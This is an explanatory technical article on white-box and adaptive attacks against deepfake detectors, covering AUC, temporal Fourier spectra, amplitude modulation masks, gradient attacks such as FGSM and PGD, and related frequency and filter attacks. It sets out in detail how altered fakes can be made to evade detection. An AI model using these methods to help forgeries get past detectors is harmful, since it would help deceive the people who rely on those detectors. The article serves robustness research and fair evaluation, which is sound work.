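# Adaptive white-box attacks on deepfake detectors: optimised frequency masks and fair robustness claims

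## Background: detectors, frequencies and adversarial examples

A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording that has been synthesised or altered, usually with deep learning, to pass for genuine. The word appeared at the end of 2017, and its meaning is still vague. Altuncu, Franqueira and Li (2024), in *Deepfake*, point out that two US bills define the term without mentioning deep learning. A deepfake detector is a classifier that scores how likely an image or video is to be synthetic or manipulated.

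Researchers usually test a detector on a collection of known fakes and known genuine videos, sometimes after blurring or compressing them. In a harsher test, an attacker with access to the detector searches for the change that most worsens its performance. In May 2026, Gu, Shao and colleagues tested their own detector, SpInShield, both ways in *Exposing and Mitigating Temporal Attack in Deepfake Video Detection*. On clean videos from six collections outside its training data, SpInShield averaged 93.3% on a measure called AUC. The average fell to 66.01% against an attacker who adjusted the strength of individual frequencies in each video. To judge that drop, a reader needs to know what AUC measures, what a frequency in a video is, and how an attacker searches.

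### From a score to a verdict

A video detector rarely processes a whole video. SpInShield takes 16 consecutive frames cropped to the face, which is 0.64 seconds of footage at 25 frames per second. Gu and colleagues keep the cropping box fixed throughout the clip because a box that moved between frames would add its own flicker. The detector outputs a number, and the verdict is "fake" if that number is at or above a chosen threshold and "real" if it is below. The image detector in Roy and Minu's *Frequency-Domain AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) maps its output to the range from 0 to 1 and uses a threshold of 0.5, a common default.

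Suppose a detector gives four fakes the scores 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.35, and four genuine videos 0.70, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10. The true positive rate is the share of fakes that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of genuine videos that it flags by mistake. Both depend on the threshold:

| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |
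| 0.50 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| 0.30 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

A lower threshold catches more fakes and raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, and AUC is the area under it. AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine video. Four fakes and four genuine videos make 16 pairs. The fakes at 0.95 and 0.80 each score higher than all four genuine videos, the one at 0.60 scores higher than three, and the one at 0.35 scores higher than two. The fake therefore scores higher in 13 of the 16 pairs, which gives an AUC of 81.25%. A perfect ranking would give 100%, and guessing would give 50%.

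AUC depends only on the ranking of the scores, so it doesn't measure how well a detector performs at any particular threshold. If all eight scores were halved, the AUC would still be 81.25%, but a detector with its threshold at 0.5 would flag nothing. A detector with a high AUC can also make many mistakes. *Beyond Spatial Frequency* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUC of 89.7% for its video detector on Celeb-DF, a standard collection of celebrity face swaps. It also reports an equal error rate of 19%, which means that at the threshold where the two error rates are equal, the detector misses 19% of fakes and flags 19% of genuine videos.

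An attacker might alter only the four fakes. If this lowers each fake's score by 0.30, the fakes score 0.65, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.05. They then outscore the genuine video in 8 of the 16 pairs, so the AUC is 50%. The attacker can also push the AUC below 50%. If the fakes score 0.35, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.02, they outscore the genuine video in only 3 pairs, and the AUC is about 19%.

A detector's measured AUC can fall below 50%. In the adaptive test by Gu and colleagues, a detector built on VideoMAE, a general-purpose video network, averaged 46.73% without their defence. Altuncu and colleagues write that no binary classifier can have an AUC below 50%, since flipping its answers would give a better one. That is reasonable advice for building a classifier, but it is wrong about measured AUC under attack, because a defender who flips the answers to cope with altered fakes ruins the detector for ordinary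 ones.

### The Fourier transform of four frames

The average brightness of a small patch of a face might be 10, 14, 10 and 6 in four successive frames. The discrete Fourier transform rewrites these four numbers as a constant plus a set of regular oscillations. It loses no information, because the inverse transform recovers the original numbers.

For each frequency the transform multiplies the signal, frame by frame, by a wave of that frequency and adds up the products. If the signal moves with the wave, the sum is large. A signal might start anywhere in its cycle, so the calculation uses two waves a quarter of a cycle apart, a cosine and a sine. The slowest oscillation that fits into four frames completes one cycle in the four. Its cosine runs 1, 0, −1, 0 and its sine runs 0, 1, 0, −1:

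- cosine sum: 10 − 10 = 0
- sine sum: 14 − 6 = 8

The amplitude, or strength of the oscillation, is the hypotenuse of a right-angled triangle whose other two sides are the two sums, so here it is √(0² + 8²) = 8. The phase, or where in its cycle the oscillation starts, depends on how the total divides between cosine and sine. Here the total is all sine, so the peak arrives a quarter of a cycle late, in the second frame.

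The next frequency is one cycle every two frames, the fastest flicker that a frame sequence can carry. Its wave runs 1, −1, 1, −1, and the sum is 10 − 14 + 10 − 6 = 0, so the signal has no flicker at that frequency. At frequency zero the wave is 1, 1, 1, 1, and the sum is 40. Dividing by the four frames gives 10, the mean brightness. Engineers call the zero-frequency component the DC term, after direct current, because it does not oscillate.

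Written compactly, for a signal x(t) of T frames,

$$X(k)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}x(t)\,e^{-j2\pi kt/T}$$

where k counts cycles per clip and the exponential packs the cosine and the sine into one complex number. The amplitude is the size of X(k) and the phase is its angle. In the example X(1) is −8j, with amplitude 8 and a phase of −90 degrees. An amplitude of 8 does not mean that the brightness moves by 8, by the way. It moves by 4 either side of the mean, and the plain sum grows with the number of frames. Some software divides by T or by its square root; Roy and Minu, who apply the transform to images, leave the sum undivided, as the formula above does.

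Changing a signal's phase can change the order of events without changing the amplitudes. The signal 14, 10, 6, 10 starts at its peak, while 10, 6, 10, 14 dips first and then rises. Both have the same amplitudes as the original (40 at frequency zero, then 8, then 0) and differ from it only in phase. Gu and colleagues rely on this when they associate amplitude with low-level properties such as lighting shifts and compression, and phase with the course of facial movement, such as lip-syncing and blinking. The division is rough, because a blink also changes amplitudes and, as they note, the frequencies of forgery traces overlap with those of real facial motion.

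With 16 frames at 25 frames per second, the transform gives nine frequencies, from zero up to 12.5 cycles per second in steps of about 1.6. These are temporal frequencies, which describe how fast the brightness at one place varies from frame to frame. Spatial frequencies describe how fast brightness varies across a single image. A clear sky contains almost only low spatial frequencies, while a picket fence or a sharp edge also contains high ones. A video of a motionless fence has strong high spatial frequencies, but its only temporal frequency is zero (the DC term).

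### Why detectors read spectra

Researchers first became interested in spectra because of a flaw in how generators built still images. In 2020 the leading image generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs), which start from a short list of random numbers and enlarge it in stages, typically doubling the resolution each time. Doubling leaves a gap at every second pixel, which the generator has to fill. These gaps form a pattern with a fixed period, and unless the generator fills them perfectly, some of that regularity survives in the finished picture. It can be far too faint to see there, but in the spectrum it is concentrated at a few specific frequencies.

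Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*, averaged the spectra of 10,000 faces from the generator StyleGAN and found a grid of bright points that real photographs lacked. They computed the spectra with the discrete cosine transform, a close relative of the Fourier transform that uses only cosines. They then trained a simple classifier, a weighted sum of its inputs, to separate StyleGAN faces from real ones. It was right 75.78% of the time when given pixels, close to the peak of about 75% reported for people playing an online guessing game with such faces. The classifier got all 10,000 test images right when given their spectra instead.

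To check the cause, Frank and colleagues trained three versions of StyleGAN on pictures of bedrooms, each with a different method of filling the gaps. The spectral classifier was 98.24% accurate on images from the crudest method, which copies the nearest pixel, and 85.96% and 84.20% accurate on images from the two smoother methods. This is good evidence that upsampling makes the trace, but it also shows that the trace depends on an engineering choice that somebody can change. Roy and Minu report that later researchers removed the artefacts with a small adjustment to a GAN's upsampling layer, which broke the detectors that relied on them. Roy and Minu's own detector, from September 2026, uses only the Fourier spectrum of each image. They tested it on five newer generators, including Midjourney v6 and DALL-E 3, and its best version was right 85.51% of the time. The images and their sizes differ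 from those of 2020, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but perfect separation by a weighted sum seems to have been specific to that period.

Video gives detectors a second source of evidence, because a face-swapping program that works frame by frame can produce frames that are each convincing but slightly inconsistent with one another. Kim and colleagues noticed a fine flutter around the eyes in fake videos that real ones did not show. Earlier frequency-based video detectors took the spatial spectrum of every frame and stacked the results. A spatial spectrum sums over the whole frame, so a flicker in one corner of an eye is obscured by the rest of the image. Kim and colleagues' detector, which other papers call PTFD, instead runs one Fourier transform per pixel, along the time axis, over 32 frames.

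In a preliminary experiment, they trained a small standard image network on these temporal spectra alone. They used three face-forgery methods for training and a fourth for testing, and rotated through all four. The average AUC was 90.3%, compared with 71.1% in the same trial for a detector that reads spatial frequencies and 77.9% for Xception, a well-known network that works on ordinary pixels. A 66-by-66-pixel patch around the left eye gave a higher AUC than the whole face, at 93.2%.

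The trace is faint, however. Before the transform, PTFD subtracts a smoothed copy of each frame, which removes most of the visible face and leaves fine residue. When Kim and colleagues skipped that step in a similar experiment, the average fell from 92.34% to 62.25%. The finished detector also performs worse on strongly compressed video, which they attribute to compression distorting the temporal information. PTFD keeps the amplitude of each temporal frequency and discards the phase. Its frequency branch therefore depends entirely on amplitude, which an attacker can raise or lower, although a second branch uses the ordinary colour frames.

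### Adversarial examples and gradients

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, but only slightly, to make a model get it wrong. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines it as a sample close to the original that changes the model's prediction to one the attacker wants, and calls the use of such samples against a finished model an evasion attack. Spam filters were an early target, in 2004. The modern work starts with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which showed that changes people could hardly perceive made image classifiers fail. In the field's standard illustration, reprinted in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a network labels a photograph "panda", then labels it "gibbon" after an unnoticeable change.

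Random changes of that size almost never have this effect, so the attacker uses a gradient to find one that does. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, so for any given input one can calculate how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. The list of these sensitivities is the gradient. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the network's weights, while the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input. To make a fake pass, the attacker slightly darkens the pixels where brightening would raise the "fake" score and slightly brightens those where it would lower the score.

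Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-line method, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

Here x is the input, y its correct label, L the model's error, and ε the largest change the attacker allows to any pixel. In one step, the method moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that increases the error, regardless of how sensitive the error is to that pixel.

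Goodfellow and colleagues use a model that outputs a weighted sum of its inputs to explain how tiny changes can add up to a different verdict. If the model has n inputs and the weights have average size m, the attack moves the output by ε × m × n. This grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input moves by more than ε. For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values. Suppose, with invented but plausible numbers, that the values run from 0 to 1, each weight is 0.001 in size, and ε is 1/255, one step of an 8-bit image. The attack then moves the output by 0.59, enough to take a fake's score from 0.95 to 0.36. If the direction of each change is random instead, every value still changes by the same amount, but most of the effects cancel and the output typically moves by about 0.0015, nearly four hundred times less.

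The measured effects are of the same order as this arithmetic suggests. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a weighted-sum classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. One gradient-sign step with ε at 0.25, on images with pixel values from 0 to 1, raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%, though people could still read the digits.

Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, can be vulnerable to small perturbations before they have learned anything. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that when such a network's weights are random, a single gradient step flips its output with a probability of at least 95%. The size of the step relative to the input is of the order of 1/√d, where d is the number of input values; for the image above, 1/√d is about a quarter of one per cent. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers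 and smooth activation functions, and it covers only untrained networks, so it doesn't carry over directly to a finished detector. Training that picks up the wrong cues may well be part of the problem for deepfake detectors, but the theorem shows that the weakness can exist without bad training data.

A single step is fast but crude, because a deep network is not a weighted sum and its gradient is accurate only close to the current input. After a large step the sensitivities have changed, and some pixel changes may push the output the wrong way. An iterative method, which *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) credits to Kurakin and co-workers, takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and trims the total change whenever it exceeds the limit. This finds better adversarial examples than a single step.

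Gradient-based attacks require the detector's weights, because the attacker must compute the gradient of the detector's score. The attacker can compute it with respect to pixels or any other adjustable quantity that feeds into the video, such as the amplitude of a temporal frequency, as long as they can trace that quantity's effect through to the score.

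## Amplitude modulation masks and what they can change

In the adaptive test of SpInShield, the attacker uses an amplitude modulation mask, which multiplies the amplitude at each temporal frequency by its own positive gain and leaves the phases unchanged. The mask can damp or exaggerate movement and flicker already in a video, but it cannot add any to a part of the picture that is perfectly still.

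### The definition

For a clip of T frames, let A(k) and P(k) be the amplitude and phase at frequency k. The mask produces a new spectrum,

$$\hat X(k)=A(k)\,e^{\Delta(k)}\,e^{jP(k)},\qquad \Delta(0)=0$$

and the inverse Fourier transform turns it back into frames. The gain is e^Δ(k). The attacker uses the detector's gradient to search for damaging values of its logarithm Δ(k), the log-amplitude perturbation. Fixing Δ(0) at zero gives the DC term a gain of one, so the average brightness over the clip stays the same. The transform of a real signal also contains a mirror copy of each oscillation, at T − k, and this copy takes the same gain. Otherwise the rebuilt frames would contain imaginary numbers.

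The four-frame patch from the previous section had brightness 10, 14, 10, 6. Its amplitude was 8 at one cycle per clip and zero at the fastest flicker. Suppose Δ is −0.5 at both frequencies, the deepest cut that Gu and colleagues allow their attacker. The gain is then 0.607, and the amplitude falls from 8 to 4.85. The frames become 10, 12.43, 10, 7.57. The peak is still in the second frame, only lower. The flicker stays at zero, because zero times any gain is zero. (In real footage, sensor noise and compression leave a little of every frequency in almost every pixel, so exact zeros are rare.)

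The exponential keeps the gains positive however far the search moves Δ. If the attacker adjusted the gain directly, a gradient step might take it to −0.607. The frames would become 10, 7.57, 10, 12.43, and the patch would darken where it used to brighten. Multiplying an oscillation by a negative number shifts its phase by half a cycle, so the attack would no longer affect amplitude alone. The exponential also makes the scale symmetrical. Δ = 0.5 gives a gain of 1.649, the reciprocal of the 0.607 given by Δ = −0.5, so a limit on the size of Δ allows the same proportional change in either direction.

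When all the non-DC frequencies take the same gain g, each new frame is g times the old frame plus (1 − g) times the average of the whole clip. At a gain of 0.607, each new frame is 61% the old frame and 39% the clip average. A blink lasting a few frames would become partly transparent, with the open eye showing through. Unequal gains give a more complicated mixture, but each new frame is still a weighted sum of the old ones.

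### From one signal to a whole face

Gu and colleagues divide the 224-by-224-pixel face into an 8-by-8 grid of 64 patches, each 28 by 28 pixels. SpInShield's 16-frame clips have nine frequencies, and the DC gain is fixed, so each patch has eight free gains and the whole clip has 512.

During SpInShield's training, a small network chooses the gains from the spectrum of each patch's average brightness. Gu and colleagues use the averages only for this choice and apply the gains to individual pixels. They compute the Fourier transform of each pixel's red, green and blue values separately across the 16 frames, multiply it by the patch's gains and invert the result. A patch contains 2,352 such signals, which all share the same eight gains. Fine detail such as skin texture therefore survives wherever the face is still. Gu and colleagues don't smooth the gains across patch borders, so neighbouring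 pixels on either side of a border can have quite different gains.

The clip contains about 2.4 million colour values, so the mask has one adjustable number for every 4,704 of them. The mask also preserves each pixel's average over time, so it cannot add a lasting colour cast or repair a static flaw. This attack would have little effect on a detector that relied on a visible seam along a motionless jaw.

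The last step, clipping, weakens these guarantees. A pixel can't be brighter than the maximum, 255 on the usual scale, so the program reduces any higher value to that maximum. For example, if a pixel runs 235, 255, 235, 215 over four frames and the gain is 1.649, the rebuilt values are about 235, 268, 235, 202, and clipping turns the 268 into 255. The pixel's average falls from 235 to about 232, and its flicker amplitude rises from zero to 13. This would happen most in bright highlights and deep shadows. Gu and colleagues therefore limit their claim of preserved phase to "before clipping".

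This construction comes from the training method, and the adaptive attack may not share it. Gu and colleagues write the attacker's perturbation as Δ, with no index for patches. They penalise abrupt changes between neighbouring frequencies but not between neighbouring patches. Their attacker knows how the training masks work, which suggests the same 512 gains per clip, but a single set of eight for the whole face would also fit the equation. They call the mask "video-specific" and score each video on ten clips, but don't state whether the ten share a mask. The number of gains matters to anyone repeating the test. Every eight-gain mask is a special case of a 512-gain mask, so under the same limit on Δ, the best 512-gain mask raises the detector's error at least as much as the best eight-gain mask.

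### Related attacks

Other attacks on detectors also suppress or disguise the traces of forgery, and several work on frequencies. The table shows the results of applying four operations to the same four frames. The filter treats the last frame as the one before the first. The last column gives the amplitude of the fastest flicker.

| Operation | Frames | Amplitude at one cycle per clip | Phase there | Flicker |
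|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 14, 10, 6 | 8 | −90° | 0 |
| Mask, Δ = −0.5 | 10, 12.43, 10, 7.57 | 4.85 | −90° | 0 |
| Pixel noise: add 1, −1, −1, −1 | 11, 13, 9, 5 | 8.25 | −76° | 2 |
| Notch at one cycle per clip | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0 | none | 0 |
| Filter: add half the previous frame, rescale to the old mean | 8.67, 12.67, 11.33, 7.33 | 5.96 | −117° | 0 |

**Additive pixel noise** is the standard adversarial attack. Here a change of one brightness level per frame moves the phase by 14 degrees and creates flicker where there was none. Gu and colleagues ran such an attack with projected gradient descent (PGD), a form of the iterative method described earlier. With 20 steps and a limit of 2/255 per pixel, SpInShield's average AUC fell from 93.3% to 79.2%. At 4/255 it fell to 65.0%, close to the 66.01% under the mask. The two attacks are limited in different ways, so these figures don't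 rank them, but they do show that adjusting at most a few hundred gains per clip can do damage comparable to adjusting 2.4 million pixel values independently.

**Changes to DCT coefficients** alter the spatial frequencies of a still image. In *Exploring Frequency Adversarial Attacks for Face Forgery Detection*, Jia, Ma and colleagues (2022) split each image into blocks, apply the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to each block, and add a perturbation to the coefficients, scaled to suit each frequency band. A DCT coefficient is a positive or negative number, and its only phase information is its sign. Adding −3 to a coefficient of 2 gives −1, so this attack can reverse an oscillation, which an amplitude mask cannot do. On the network ResNet-50, the frequency attack alone made the detector pass 29.3% of the fakes it had previously caught, compared with 60.2% for pixel noise and 65.4% for the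 version Jia and colleagues recommend, which alternates between the two. The frequency attack transferred better than pixel noise to a second network, Xception, which it fooled with 15.9% of the fakes made against ResNet-50, compared with 2.3% for pixel noise.

Like an amplitude modulation mask, the attack in *A Novel Adversarial Gray-Box Attack on DCT-based Face Deepfake Detectors* (Guarnera, Guarnera and colleagues, 2025) multiplies a fake image's DCT coefficients. It measures a statistic of each DCT frequency in real and in fake images, then rescales the fake's coefficients by the ratio. If the statistic measures spread, as is usual for DCT coefficients, the ratio is positive and no coefficient changes sign. The attacker needs to know how the detector extracts its features but doesn't need its trained weights. The attack makes a fake's spectrum resemble a real one, whereas a gradient-trained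 mask may change the spectrum in any way that lowers the detector's performance. Guarnera and colleagues report that the attack significantly degrades detectors' performance on fakes from both GANs and the newer diffusion models.

**Notch filtering** removes a narrow band of frequencies by setting the mask's gain there to zero, a value the exponential form approaches but never reaches. Gu and colleagues used temporal notches to look for weak points in nine existing detectors. Among the detectors that process a video frame by frame with a running memory, AUC fell by up to 41.2% relative to the unfiltered result.

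In still images, a notch can erase the bright spots that a GAN's upsampling leaves in the spectrum. Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Dodging DeepFake Detection via Implicit Spatial-Domain Notch Filtering*, found that disc-shaped notches removed the checkerboard pattern only when a person placed them, because the spots' positions differ between generators and change when the image is resized or rotated. Huang and colleagues instead added noise to break up the pattern and trained a network to clean the image afterwards, which cut the accuracy of three detectors by 36.79% on average. An attacker with the detector's gradient has less need for manual placement, since the gradient indicates which frequencies affect the score.

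**Learned linear filters** replace each sample of a signal with a weighted sum of itself and its neighbours. In the frequency domain this multiplies each amplitude by a gain, as the mask does, but it generally shifts the phase as well. In the table, adding half of the previous frame delays the peak by about three tenths of a frame. Only a filter that weights past and future samples equally avoids such shifts. In *Malafide*, Panariello, Ge and colleagues (2023) trained filters against detectors of synthetic speech. They fixed the central weight at 1 and left the others free, so the filters could shift the phase. They trained one filter per speech-synthesis method, and it also worked on recordings it had not been trained on. The filters raised the equal error rate of the detector AASIST from 0.71% to 13.87%. One filter, trained against another detector, had pronounced dips, in effect notches,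 at frequencies including about 450 Hz, 900 Hz and 1.3 kHz.

*2D-Malafide* (Galdi, Panariello and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to pictures of faces. Without an attack, the detector CADDM had an equal error rate of at most 2.5% on each of five kinds of fake. Filters of 27 by 27 and 81 by 81 pixels raised it to between 46% and 64%. They also distorted the faces badly, sometimes beyond recognition, so many of the results would be useless as deepfakes. Filters of 3 by 3 left the faces recognisable, although with unnatural colours, and raised the error rate to no more than 4.84%. The error rates above 46% are therefore better evidence of how CADDM handles damaged images than of how it handles convincing forgeries.

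**Multiplicative fingerprint removal** also uses multiplication, but it acts on pixels and has a different target. In *Untraceable DeepFakes via Traceable Fingerprint Elimination*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attack systems that identify which generator made an image. They argue that added noise only covers a generator's fingerprint, while multiplying the image by a matrix changes the fingerprint itself. Their attack succeeded 97.08% of the time on average against six such systems, compared with 87.11% for the best earlier method. In practice, their "matrix" is a neural network that redraws the image, followed by blurring. Calling this multiplication explains little, because any altered image equals the original times some matrix, as long as no original pixel is zero. However, Lai and colleagues show that their changes correlate strongly with the image content, which is evidence that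 they differ in kind from ordinary noise. With temporal masks, multiplication does restrict the possible changes, since thousands of signals share each gain and a frequency with zero amplitude stays at zero.

### Does phase carry the meaning?

Gu and colleagues justify an amplitude-only attack partly by the division mentioned earlier, in which amplitude carries low-level properties and phase carries facial movement. They add that forgery programs tend to leave their traces in amplitude, and that networks learn amplitude statistics more easily than the dynamics of a face. Changing phase convincingly also takes an attacker a lot of effort. If all this is right, a mask can remove the cues a detector wrongly relies on without changing the meaning of the video, and a good detector's output should hardly change.

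Oppenheim, Lim and colleagues (1979) rebuilt a picture from its phase alone and got something like a sharpened, noisy version of the original. When they used amplitude alone, they got a small bright region on a dark background that did not resemble the original. Oppenheim and Lim later combined the amplitudes of one picture with the phases of another, and the result was recognisable as the picture that supplied the phases. The usual explanation is that phase determines where the edges are. *On the role of spatial phase and phase correlation in vision, illusion* repeats this explanation but notes that the relative importance of phase and amplitude is debated.

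Work on image classifiers gives the claim some support, because it suggests that networks can rely on amplitude in ways that people don't and that training can reduce this reliance. In *Amplitude-Phase Recombination*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2021) combined the phase of a revolver picture with the amplitudes of a jigsaw puzzle picture. People still saw a revolver, but a convolutional network classified the result as a jigsaw puzzle. Chen and colleagues then trained networks on such mixtures, labelling each one by the picture that supplied its phase. Combined with ordinary image variations, this training reduced one network's average error on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted pictures from 30.8% to 11.5%. SpInShield's training applies much the same idea to time.

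Chen and colleagues also trained networks on various combinations of the amplitude and phase spectra and concluded that both contain useful information about the class. In *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations*, Yıldırım (2026) combined the magnitudes of one picture's internal values with the signs or phases of another's inside four image classifiers. Near the end of the networks, 75% to 91% of the predictions followed the picture that had supplied the signs or phases. But the same swap on raw pixels, where a mask operates, moved the prediction only about 14% of the time in the two networks he examined most closely. When he replaced the individual magnitudes with an average, three of the classifiers stayed close to their normal accuracy and ResNet-50 fell almost to chance. How much amplitude matters therefore depends on the network and the stage of processing.

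A mask that changes amplitude and keeps phase can do more than brighten or dim a clip. The frame sequences 10, 14, 10, 6 and 10, 12.43, 10, 7.57 agree in phase at every frequency of the four-frame transform, yet neither is a scaled copy of the other. *The Importance of Phase in Signals* (Oppenheim and Lim, 1981) reports that phase alone is often enough to reconstruct a finite-length signal except for its overall scale. That reconstruction needs the phase at additional frequencies between those of the transform, where the mask doesn't preserve it. *Signal Reconstruction from Phase* (Hayes, Lim and Oppenheim, 1980) derives similar conditions under which amplitude alone determines a signal. Amplitude can therefore hold far more than a summary of lighting and compression, even if people can't read a picture from it.

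The length of the window matters too. Milios and Oppenheim (1983) note that in speech, phase is relatively unimportant to listeners when the transform covers a short stretch, but carries most of the intelligibility over a long one. This makes sense because with short windows, the order of the windows already conveys the order of the sounds. SpInShield's clips last 0.64 seconds, long enough to contain a whole blink but only part of a sentence. Findings about hearing can't show how the meaning of such a clip divides between amplitude and phase, but they give reason to doubt any general rule that leaves out window length.

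The division between amplitude and phase also depends on the transform. *A Mathematical Theory of Phase-Consistent Information Bottleneck for Cross-Domain Generalization* uses wavelets, which measure frequencies locally instead of over the whole signal, and includes a lemma stating that changing wavelet amplitudes also shifts the phases slightly. An amplitude mask can also alter the phases a detector measures if the detector analyses a different stretch of frames from the one the attacker used.

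Even within a single transform, a mask that keeps every phase can still change the order of events. Suppose a patch has both a slow oscillation and a flicker, and its brightness over four frames is 13, 11, 13, 3. The second frame is a dip between two brighter ones. Applying Δ = −0.5 to the flicker alone changes the frames to 11.82, 12.18, 11.82, 4.18, which makes the second frame the brightest. The dip becomes a peak even though no phase has changed, because the shape of a signal depends on how its oscillations add up.

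Gu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that preserving phase does not guarantee that the meaning of facial motion survives, since reweighting and clipping can alter useful forensic evidence. Their phase-only test suggests the same, as SpInShield also did worse when they removed all amplitude information. If AUC falls under the mask, the detector may have relied on a fragile shortcut, as Gu and colleagues suspect, or the mask may have weakened real evidence of forgery, and AUC alone can't distinguish the two.

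## Fixed tests, adaptive tests and what the attacker knows

Gu and colleagues call their mask test an "adaptive white box evaluation". "White-box" means that the attacker knows the detector, in this case its architecture, weights and preprocessing. "Adaptive" means that someone designed the attack after the defence was complete, with that defence in mind. An attack can have either property without the other, since an attacker who knows everything about a detector can still use a generic attack, and one who knows very little can still tailor an attack to the defence. Researchers often conflate the two terms, probably because the most damaging attacks tend to be both.

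### Knowledge and tailoring

The labels for knowledge are loose. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, complained that researchers used "white-box", "grey-box", "black-box" and "no-box" for slightly different situations, often giving one word several meanings. They declined to redefine the words and listed the facts that a defender might reveal or keep secret:

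- the model's architecture and its weights
- the training algorithm and the training data
- any randomness used at test time (the values drawn, or only their distribution)
- if the weights are secret, whether the attacker may send queries, and whether a query returns a score or only a verdict

A white-box attacker knows the detector's architecture, weights and defence, and the distribution of any random values but not the values drawn. A black-box attacker can at most query the detector, or develops the attack on a substitute model. "Grey-box" covers everything in between, so the term means little without a list of what the attacker knows.

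In their definition, an adaptive attack is "constructed after a defense has been completely specified". It exploits knowledge of the defence and is restricted only by the threat model. If the defender then changes the defence, the old attack is no longer adaptive and a new one is needed.

White-box attacks can be generic or tailored to the defence. Stochastic activation pruning, a defence from 2018, randomly switches off some of a network's internal values each time the network runs. Its designers tested it with full access to the network, but their attack took a single step along a gradient that reflected only one random draw. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradients from ten random draws before each step. Their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR, a collection of small colour photographs, to 0% when each pixel could change by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 8/255).

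The same contrast exists when the attacker knows only part of the detector. Many recent detectors consist of a backbone, a large published network that the developer leaves unchanged, and a small classification head trained on top. Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026) attacked such detectors in *Backbone is All You Need*, knowing the backbone but not the head. A generic method from image recognition, which pushes the backbone's output away from its original value, changed the verdict on 50% of the images that a detector with CLIP as its backbone had classified correctly. Their own method, designed for fake-image detectors, changed the verdict on all of them.

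Black-box attackers can tailor their attacks too. Blacklight is a defence that looks for series of suspiciously similar queries and rejects them. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) describes how an attack called OARS evades Blacklight without needing the model's weights, by adjusting existing query attacks according to which queries are rejected. Most black-box tests of detectors, however, run published query attacks with their default settings.

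A defender can't always decide how much an attacker knows. Some detectors have no trained classifier. They pass an image through the autoencoders of known generators (the components that compress and rebuild pictures) and flag it if one of them rebuilds it almost perfectly. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) points out that whoever generated the image already has the relevant autoencoder, and so has white-box access to the detector's key component even if the defender has disclosed nothing. This applies only to generators that people run themselves, because customers of a closed image service never receive its autoencoder.

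### Average, worst on the list, worst in the budget

Suppose a detector flags anything that scores 0.5 or more, and a tester applies three fixed distortions to four fakes. The scores below are invented.

| Fake | JPEG | Blur | Noise | Lowest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Share flagged | 75% | 75% | 75% | 25% |

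The detection rate is 75% both on average over the suite and under the worst single distortion. But each distortion hides a different fake, so an attacker who can choose among the three for each fake gets three of the four past the detector. An attacker who can search freely might find a change that hides D as well, which would reduce the detection rate to zero.

In symbols, let c(x) be 1 if the detector flags x and 0 if it doesn't, let a₁ to a_m be the distortions on the list, and let B(x) be the set of all altered versions of x that the perturbation budget allows. For n fakes, an evaluation may report:

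$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{suite average} &= \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} c\big(a_j(x_i)\big)\\
\text{worst on the list, per item} &= \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{j}\, c\big(a_j(x_i)\big)\\
\text{worst in the budget} &= \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{x'\in B(x_i)} c(x')
\end{aligned}
$$

The per-item worst can't exceed the suite average, because a minimum can't exceed a mean. The worst in the budget is guaranteed to be at least as low as the per-item worst only if the budget includes every distortion on the list. A budget of amplitude masks doesn't include video compression, for example, because compression changes phases as well as amplitudes. A detector could therefore withstand every permitted mask and still fail on a compressed file.

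The same ordering applies to AUC. Because AUC compares pairs of fake and genuine items, an attacker minimises it by giving each fake its lowest possible score and, if allowed to alter genuine items too, giving each of those its highest.

Nobody can find the exact worst case within the attack budget for a large network, because the budget allows far too many altered versions to try them all. An attack finds one damaging version, but there may be worse ones, so the performance measured under attack is an upper limit on the detector's true worst-case performance. If the budget includes every distortion on the fixed list, and one of those distortions does more damage than the version the attack found, the attack has failed to find the worst case.

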